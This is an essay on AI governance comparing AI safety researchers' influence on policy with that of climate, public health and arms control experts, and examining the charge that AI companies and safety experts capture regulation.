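# AI Safety Researchers' Influence on Policy Compared with That of Climate, Public Health and Arms Control Experts

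## Four expert communities and how experts influence governments

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They work in companies, universities, nonprofits and government. Since 2023 several governments have founded public institutes to test advanced AI systems and hired some of these researchers to do the testing. Others sit on advisory panels, hold fellowships in government offices or have taken political appointments. Critics on several sides call this capture, meaning roughly that an interested group has come to steer public policy. Defenders reply that governments facing a technical danger have always relied on specialists, and that experts in climate, public health and nuclear arms control gained their influence in similar ways. That reply can be checked against the record of those older fields.

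### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of professionals with recognised expertise whose knowledge governments draw on. The standard definition comes from Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. According to Haas, the members share four things: values that give them a reason to act; beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would relieve it; their field's standards for weighing evidence; and a policy aim that they are convinced will improve human welfare.

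Haas's own example, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), is the group that pressed for limits on the industrial gases that were thinning the ozone layer. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of that group, lists the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina at the University of California, the NASA physicist Robert Watson and the American diplomat Richard Benedick, among others. They wanted to protect people from the effects of a thinner ozone layer (the value) and believed that chlorine from the gases destroyed ozone (the causal belief). They relied on atmospheric measurements and chemical models (the tests) and sought cuts in production and use (the policy aim). Members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas, who was broadly sympathetic, listed "the capture of various decision-making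 channels" among their methods.

Haas argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In his example of international whaling management, whale scientists, whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners all sought to influence the rules, but only the scientists counted as an epistemic community. The test is demanding, and it is hard to apply from outside because the members themselves decide what counts as damaging evidence. Haas concedes in a footnote that outsiders may be unable to evaluate a community's standards of validity.

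An epistemic community is also narrower than a profession. Economists form a profession, and Keynesian economists, who have their own values and preferred policies, could form an epistemic community within it. AI safety researchers relate to computer science in a similar way, though scholars dispute whether they meet all four of Haas's conditions.

Later writers found the definition too generous to experts. Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, lists the main criticisms: researchers took experts' access to decision-makers for granted, experts may not have better answers than officials who deal with a problem daily, and Haas's criteria leave too little room for members' personal and professional interests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most studies had looked only at scientists.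 On Machoň's reading, Cross attributes a community's influence mainly to its internal cohesion, which comes from a common culture, selective recruitment and frequent in-person meetings.

### The four communities

Climate scientists include atmospheric physicists, oceanographers, ecologists and specialists in the effects of warming on societies. They warn that greenhouse gases from human activity are heating the planet and that the damage will grow as emissions continue. Universities and public research agencies employ most of them. Their main route to governments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. The IPCC reviews published work in long reports and does no research of its own. Governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line.

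Public health experts are epidemiologists, physicians, statisticians and others who study disease in populations. They warn about sudden epidemics and slow hazards such as tobacco and poor diet. They work for health ministries, national agencies, universities and hospitals, and give much of their advice through committees. The main international body is the World Health Organization (WHO). *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) describes WHO's many kinds of committee and draws on interviews with 35 senior staff. Some are standing committees with formal rules, such as the expert committee on essential medicines. Others are one-off technical meetings, whose reports are not supposed to count as WHO recommendations. WHO nonetheless widely promoted one such report in 2016, which proposed a tax on sugary drinks, so even in an old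 institution it can be unclear whether a report is expert opinion or official advice.

The Cold War arms control community brought together physicists who understood nuclear weapons and strategists who reasoned about how rival powers would use them. They warned that an unrestrained arms race made nuclear war more likely. They were employed by weapons laboratories, universities and research institutes with defence contracts, and in Washington they worked through bodies such as the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating a shared international understanding of arms control, and describes it as a collection of factions that found common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield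 (2020) cites the community's part in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

AI safety researchers are harder to define as a group. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observes that the community has no formal membership and is identified by shared concerns, which range from the end of humanity to the worsening of existing social and political problems. Many members came through effective altruism, a movement that took shape around Oxford and tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Frazier also includes people who build AI systems professionally. Writing in 2020, Belfield looked at a wider population that included engineers and campaigners as well as safety specialists, and found that almost all were employees,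 mostly in large corporate and academic laboratories. No government then had an AI safety institute where they could work.

Two national bodies now matter most. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 (the UK institute). The American body (the US centre) began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes both, along with a Japanese institute, as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main task is to evaluate what an AI system can do, for example whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or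 make a biological weapon. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Two other expert groups write reports for governments around the world. The first, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which reviews AI capabilities and risks. The report grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel), consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

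### Speed, channels and legitimacy

Experts' influence on governments varies in speed, route and perceived legitimacy. Speed here means the time between the first serious expert warnings and the creation of a government body with the staff and budget to act on them. Haas argued that crises shorten this time because they leave officials unsure what is happening, and sometimes even where their own political interests lie, so officials turn to people who can explain cause and effect. Cross, as summarised by Belfield, adds that experts are more persuasive in the early or technical phases of policymaking, before the terms of debate are set. A government that moves early can prevent more harm but has less evidence to go on.

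Experts can influence governments through direct or indirect channels. Machoň explains that governments use direct channels when they give experts a part in the decision or make them responsible for making and applying the policy. Experts use indirect channels when they hold symposia alongside political talks or publish studies. In Machoň's case study of debris in orbit around the Earth, indirect influence led to direct influence. Scientific associations helped put the subject on the agenda of a UN committee, which later adopted guidelines under the influence of a coordinating body of experts from the space agencies. An IPCC report is an indirect channel. A safety researcher who joins the UK institute comes closer to a direct one, although ministers still make the decision because the institute has no regulatory powers.

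Experts' access to politicians is weak evidence of why they were consulted or who is using whom. Haas allowed that governments sometimes consult experts to justify what they already intend to do, and to have someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. But he also thought that experts consulted for these reasons might still move policy towards goals the politicians had never had in mind.

Expert advice has legitimacy, in the broad sense, when it is accepted as a proper basis for public decisions. This legitimacy divides into credibility, relevance and fair procedure. The division comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), which calls relevance "salience" and uses "legitimacy" only for fair procedure. Advice is credible when its audience thinks it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant when it bears on a choice the decision-maker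 faces and arrives in time. The procedure is fair when the people affected believe that those who produced the advice were unbiased and took their values and circumstances into account.

Different audiences judge all three differently. Few ministers can check a climate model or a test of an AI system, so they judge credibility from the names and institutions involved. Cash and colleagues argue that a serious shortfall in any one of the three can make the whole effort fail. Their example of irrelevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments largely ignored because it answered questions they were not asking. For unfairness, they cite the early IPCC, whose organisers had given priority to peer review and the vetting of participants. Delegates from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

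Fixing one weakness can make another worse. Close contact with officials helps experts ask useful questions, but it can also make their answers look political. The WHO staff interviewed by Gopinathan and colleagues had faced this problem, and their standard for an independent committee required autonomy from the body that convenes or funds it, from its members' employers and from those who will receive its advice. Few advisory bodies in any of the four fields would meet all three conditions.

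### Honest brokers and issue advocates

An expert community with good access and sound evidence may still not have settled how its members should use them. In *SERIES*, an introduction to the framework of his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes several roles. An honest broker clarifies the options open to a government and sometimes adds to them. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows where a customer could go without recommending a destination. An issue advocate narrows the options, often to one. A pure scientist stays out of policy, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. The Swiss science website naturalsciences.ch gives Switzerland's Covid-19 taskforce as an example of an arbiter.

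Suppose a researcher has found that an AI system can help a novice make a pathogen. The researcher would act as an honest broker by setting out the likely results of licensing, liability rules, voluntary testing and doing nothing, and as an issue advocate by urging a legislature to adopt licensing. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which the expert presents a political preference as though it followed from the science. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy.

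Pielke's ideal of the honest broker fits uneasily with Haas's definition of an epistemic community, which includes having a policy aim. Members will therefore lean towards advocacy unless some institution counteracts this. Pielke partly accepts the problem. He doubts that any individual can be an honest broker on a contested question and would leave the job to well-constituted committees. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, goes further and argues that all analysis serves some constituency. It says experts should admit this and still try to help the public solve its problem. The right role also depends on the situation. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado, where people mostly want to know what to do, with abortion policy, where they disagree about values. Much of the argument over AI safety is about whether AI is more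 like the tornado or abortion policy.

### Why these cases, and where they differ

Climate, public health and arms control are useful comparisons because experts in each field warned of large-scale harm, asked governments to restrain something that powerful parties valued, and addressed officials who could not easily check their claims. All three also produced official bodies with a long enough history to examine. These fields are not a random sample, because governments listened to experts in each. They can therefore show how influential expert communities behave, but not how often governments ignore such warnings.

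The fields also differ in how much evidence they have. Climate researchers can test projections against decades of temperature measurements, and public health researchers can test theirs against counts of illness and death that go back even further. AI safety researchers have had only a few years to study systems like today's, and some of the harms they fear most have not happened.

In arms control, the dangerous technology belonged to states. The American government owned the weapons, paid many of the people who understood them and received their advice, so the state was the obvious threat to an expert's independence. In the ozone case, DuPont, the largest producer of the gases, was one of the parties that the experts had to win over. Private firms build the most advanced AI and employ many of the people who study its dangers. Araujo and colleagues report that analysts worry the new institutes'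 relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. The institutes have to work with the companies because the companies hold the systems they need to test. When the US centre was new, it learned the details of the leading companies' models because those companies had volunteered to share them.

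## Three meanings of capture and what would prove each

When a government body learns about AI models from the companies that build them, as the US centre did, critics tend to talk of capture, a word they use for three different things. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry against the public interest. Cultural capture happens when officials adopt an interested group's outlook through shared identity, status or social ties, without bribery or pressure. Epistemic capture happens when an interested group controls the knowledge on which officials and the public rely. An agency can be captured in one of these ways but not the others, so each charge needs its own evidence.

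### Regulatory capture

The modern idea of capture begins with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

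Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce. Existing firms gain more from rules that keep newcomers out than from government cash, which would attract newcomers seeking a share. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air travel, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Producers win out over consumers because a compact group can organise, lobby and reward politicians more easily than a mass of ill-informed consumers can (ProMarket, 2021).

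Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Limits on four-wheel trucks were stricter in states where rail journeys were short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or more of the roads had good surfaces. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation between states. The pattern thus reflected the railroads' interest as well as an ordinary public reason for the limits, which was to protect the roads.

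Writers on technology law still use this model. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Stigler in arguing that the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Later scholars added the opposite case, in which an industry obtains weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this "corrosive" capture, as distinct from anticompetitive capture. A company that lobbies for strict licensing fits Stigler's model, while one that lobbies to remove licensing from a bill fits the corrosive model. A critic who does not specify which kind they mean can treat any lobbying as evidence of capture.

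A burden on small firms doesn't prove capture either. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's model, accepted that a rule can help the public and still favour incumbents. One example in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) is the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Large drug companies can afford this proof far more easily than small ones.

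### Cultural capture

The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture to explain why American financial regulators gave banks so much of what they wanted before the crisis of 2007–2009. Older theories explained capture by material motives, such as the hope of a well-paid job in banking. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thought this incomplete because many officials seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. He proposed three ways they could have come to believe it.

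The first is identity. People trust those they see as members of their own group. In experiments, people assigned to groups at random trust members of their own group more and give them more money. Financial regulators and bank lobbyists were often the same sort of people at different points in their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists. Until 2010 no agency had consumer protection as its main job, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. When a team setting up the new consumer bureau visited a large bank that year, an official from the bank's existing regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the official for one of the visitors.

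Status works differently, because people defer to those they look up to even when the prestige comes from something irrelevant. Finance had money and glamour, and at its peak it hired 40 per cent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. It also had intellectual prestige. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of the new risk models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a theory backed by famous economists.

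Kwak's remaining route to capture is through relationships. People are reluctant to harm those they meet regularly, and industry can afford to meet regulators often. In early 2011, the chair of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that large institutions and corporations probably accounted for over 90 per cent of its 475 meetings in the previous five months.

Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he recalled that the hard part of writing the paper had been distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. An official may agree with bankers because of dinners and shared schooling, or because the official read some economics and found it convincing. Cultural capture also need not produce bad policy, since it may only tip officials towards one of several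 reasonable views of the public interest.

### Epistemic capture

A group can control knowledge in several ways. It can fund research and so influence which questions scientists ask. It can release only the data about its own products that helps its case. Or it can frame the problem by shaping which harms officials think matter and how they measure them.

Kwak summarises the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of "information capture", in which interest groups bury an agency in complex material rather than keep information from it. American agencies must consider every submission, so a group with enough lawyers and consultants can use up the staff's time and attention, leaving officials to rely on material they cannot assess. Kwak also cites Nicholas Bagley's point that an agency acting in good faith may depend on information from the firms it regulates and have no means of checking it.

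Experts can themselves fall under an industry's influence. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, attributes capture more to ordinary economic incentives than to corruption, and applies the idea to his own profession. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), by Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, raises a different concern. It suggests that politicians who follow scientists on social media may mistake the views of the most visible ones for a field's consensus, and adds that researchers have yet to explore how such popularity affects regulation.

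Epistemic capture requires control, meaning that contrary evidence either did not reach officials or reached officials who could not judge it. Reliance on specialists is not enough to show capture, since governments rely on specialists for almost everything.

### Interviews on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how regulatory capture might occur in American AI policy. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad policy that industry did not cause is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good policy. The paper treats cultural capture as one mechanism that can lead to regulatory capture.

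Direct mechanisms act on policymakers. They include lobbying, obstruction of procedures, donations, job prospects, control of information and cultural ties. Indirect mechanisms act on intermediaries, such as academics, think tanks, journalists, private auditors, standards bodies or the public, who then influence policymakers.

In January and February 2024 Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The team did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Wei showed the interviewees a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the six they chose most often.

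| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would cost America a race with China; offering companies' own safety policies as the model for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research and supplying the computing power it needs |
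| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and their training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to "builders" or wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Four of these six channels concern what officials and the public know or pay attention to, so they are closer to epistemic capture than to Stigler's bargain between firms and politicians. Only one interviewee raised information overload, the mechanism Wagner described. None thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way the bank regulators Kwak described had identified with banks.

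Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so were not trying to protect a market, which was a reason tied to conditions in early 2024. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost billions of dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that capture had already occurred in American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

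The counts show which channels a small, non-random sample of informed people considered important after seeing a list. They do not measure influence. Wei and colleagues also studied only harmful influence by companies, so their study provides no evidence on whether researchers, donors or campaigners had comparable influence. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in fifteen interviews, but no other goal came up in even half of the interviews. This disagreement makes it harder to show that a policy went against the public interest.

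### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss hold that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily. Regulation, on their definition, must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Proof has three parts:

- a statement of the public interest specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
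- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Evidence that an industry benefited meets none of these requirements on its own. Almost any rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so, as the economist Roger Noll observed, anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter lists reasons other than capture that a decision may match an industry's wishes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). The agency may be representing the industry as it would any other group, it may have good reasons to give weight to some feature of the firms, or the industry and the public may want the same thing.

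Carpenter and Moss apply this to a workplace standard for cotton dust. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued it because its cost kept out new competitors. But the standard might equally have survived through inertia, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public supported it.

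Statements of intent can mislead too. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do, not what it did. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to full proof, but even there they find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action insufficient.

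They concede that such a high bar may cause them to miss real cases. They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. Proving capture therefore isn't enough to show that an agency should be closed.

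### Groups outside industry

The idea of capture can apply to AI safety researchers, who are not a regulated industry (though some work for one), because a group needs no profit motive to capture policy. Stigler asked when "an industry (or other group of like-minded people)" can use the state for its purposes. Carpenter and Moss accept that labour unions or activists could capture a regulation, because they may value safety or the environment more than the public does. Goanta and colleagues say the same of civil society groups and, increasingly, academia.

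A claim of capture must identify an interest that can be compared with the public's. A policy aim is not enough, because every epistemic community has one by definition, and all their advice would then count as capture. A shared outlook is not enough either. Kwak notes that people who join the US Environmental Protection Agency probably already hold strong views about protecting the environment, but that is the agency's purpose. Some critics say that environmental groups have captured the agency, a charge that other scholars reject. To prove it, the critics would have to show that the groups caused the agency to go further than its mandate and the public's preferences could justify.

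The direction of influence also matters. Researchers who persuade officials to adopt their priorities are exercising influence. If a company funds those researchers because their conclusions suit it, they may be helping the company capture policy, even if they are sincere. Evidence that one of these is happening is not necessarily evidence of the other.

### A test for each charge

The table turns the three definitions into tests that apply to any group, whether or not it is an industry.

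| Charge | Who influences whom | Route | Outcome to show | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | A regulated industry, or another group with a stated special interest, influences lawmakers or regulators | Lobbying, donations, job prospects, or the cultural and epistemic routes below | Policy moves away from a stated public interest and towards the group's | The policy moved before the group acted, or it served the public at least as well as the alternatives |
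| Cultural capture | An interested group influences the officials who deal with it | Shared identity, status or social ties | Officials adopt the group's outlook | Officials held the outlook before they had the ties, or officials without the ties adopted it as often |
| Epistemic capture | An interested group influences officials and the public, often through researchers or journalists | Control of research, data or framing | Officials rely on knowledge that they cannot check or replace | Contrary evidence reached officials who were able to judge it |

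American financial regulation before the crisis, where Kwak supplies most of the facts, gives a different result on each test.

The evidence that regulatory capture drove financial deregulation is strong for some decisions and weak for the policy as a whole. A 1994 law protected borrowers according to the type of mortgage, whoever the lender was, yet the Federal Reserve declined to examine mortgage lenders that were not banks. Another regulator let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection so that it looked sounder than it was. It is hard to see how such decisions served the public interest. But much of the deregulation could be defended on the respectable argument that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. Intent and action are also hard to prove. While a customer was suing Citibank over late fees, the bank's regulator proposed a rule that favoured Citibank, and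 the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The regulator may have been doing the bank a favour or may simply have read the statute that way. Kwak concludes that the banks achieved "the practical equivalent of capture" but that the case for capture in the strict sense is weaker.

The evidence for cultural capture is suggestive. Kwak documents officials' ties to bankers, the bankers' prestige and the outlook that officials came to share with them. However, presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed some officials who had favoured deregulation long before they came to Washington, and cultural capture does not explain those officials' views. Comparing officials who had close ties to banks with those who did not would test the explanation for the rest, but Kwak does not have such a comparison.

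The one good piece of evidence for epistemic capture is that the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, then made almost no use of the oversight powers it had gained in return. On wider policy, officials heard plenty of dissent. When Citibank's regulator proposed in 2003 to free national banks from more state laws, it received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of it. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy did not change. The officials there were able to judge Rajan's argument but judged it wrongly, so epistemic capture fits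 the case of the capital models better than it fits financial policy in general.

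## The charge that AI companies use safety arguments to shape regulation

Several heads of AI companies have warned that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and some have asked governments to regulate them. Critics accuse them of using these warnings for commercial gain, but disagree about what the companies want. Some think that large developers promote fear to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others think that the companies talk about distant dangers and voluntary standards to avoid binding laws on the harm they already cause. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the first charge is anticompetitive capture and the second is corrosive capture. If the first is right, large developers should support a tough licensing bill, whereas if the second is right, they should oppose it.

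### Fear as a barrier to rivals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licences. He was testifying at the first of six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) reports that the 21 witnesses at these hearings came overwhelmingly from the technology industry.

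Critics of licensing feared the kind of closed market that Stigler had found in air travel. A licence would burden any small company, but it would be hardest on developers of open models, who publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it if a regulator objects, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Altman had told the senators that the rules should spare small companies and open models below a certain level of capability. But as their models improve, small developers who are exempt one year may lose the exemption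 the next.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, made the same charge from inside government. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

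He returned to the subject the following September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

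Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down and should stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wrote that they wanted antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". He also accused them of seeking an approval process to replace product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harms them. He questioned METR's independence as well. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were overblown and "becoming a panic".

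The charge could hold even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf (2026), who unlike Sacks wants more regulation, is willing to suppose in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed then would tend to preserve its lead, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to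 Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly thinks that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

### Voluntary standards in place of law

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe has protected AI companies from regulation. Until a few years ago, he writes, officials who discussed the risks of AI meant documented problems such as discrimination. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened to be expensive for developers. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission,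 repeated the statement's words in a speech that also praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed. In Kayser-Bril's view, the talk of future risks made current ones seem small and let the companies argue that only they could control what they had built.

The AI Act that the EU went on to adopt in 2024 does not fit the charge well, although the sequence of events is suggestive. The Act kept binding rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It also included new duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so alarm about advanced AI had, if anything, added to the law's requirements.

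In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how safety work can displace law even when no one exaggerates a danger. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does AI safety research, so this criticism comes partly from within the field. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that people can use technology to reduce the burden that law places on them, either by avoiding existing rules or by influencing future ones. One of their examples of avoidance is synthetic data, which imitates real people's records but arguably falls outside privacy law. Their main example of influence is testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

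Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published if-then policies, under which they will add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous, which implies that their voluntary policies are adequate, but they also imply that it is too early to legislate by describing the science of testing as young. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, and better tests make the voluntary policies more credible. Legislators therefore have a reason to wait at every stage.

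Yew and Judge quote the companies making both halves of this argument. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that public effort should go into developing them. In 2024 Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He was discussing SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

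Yew and Judge think public institutes can lend authority to this arrangement. The UK institute often does not publish its test results or say whether companies acted on them. Yew and Judge compare such evaluations to the work of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds. That comparison fits private evaluators better than the UK institute, which is publicly funded. Deepak P. had warned earlier, in *AI Safety* (2024), that the idea of safety could give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety".

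Yew and Judge say that the tests can protect people and still steer regulators away from binding rules. Their argument is hard to refute because almost any safety work a company does could do both. To prove the charge, a critic would need a case in which legislators dropped a rule because voluntary testing seemed sufficient.

The fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, comes closest to a test of the charge. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US centre in August 2024 with much of the industry's resistance to the bill. OpenAI opposed it a year after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, which counts against the claim that the company wanted strict rules to exclude its rivals. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators had made many of them, Amodei wrote that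 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### A count of capture in news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to document the industry's influence. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories and earlier studies. From these they listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
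|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking jobs in the industry or owning shares in it |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry consortia |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down harm, posing as a guardian of safety |

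They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

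The final count was 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and public debate, and elusion of law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 per cent of the articles and misinterpreted them in 14 per cent, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. About half of the articles also contained a narrative justifying the influence. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent), followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent), appeals to the national interest, such as winning a race in AI, and then competitiveness (12 per cent).

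Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs and cannot show that any mechanism changed a regulation. They also acknowledge that their sample, and Reuters' habits as a news agency, may have affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, which suggests that the choice of sample mattered a great deal.

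Some of what Birhane and colleagues count as capture does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company can break copyright law without having influenced the people who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated violations raise doubts about enforcement, and that unpunished lawbreaking may become normal over time.

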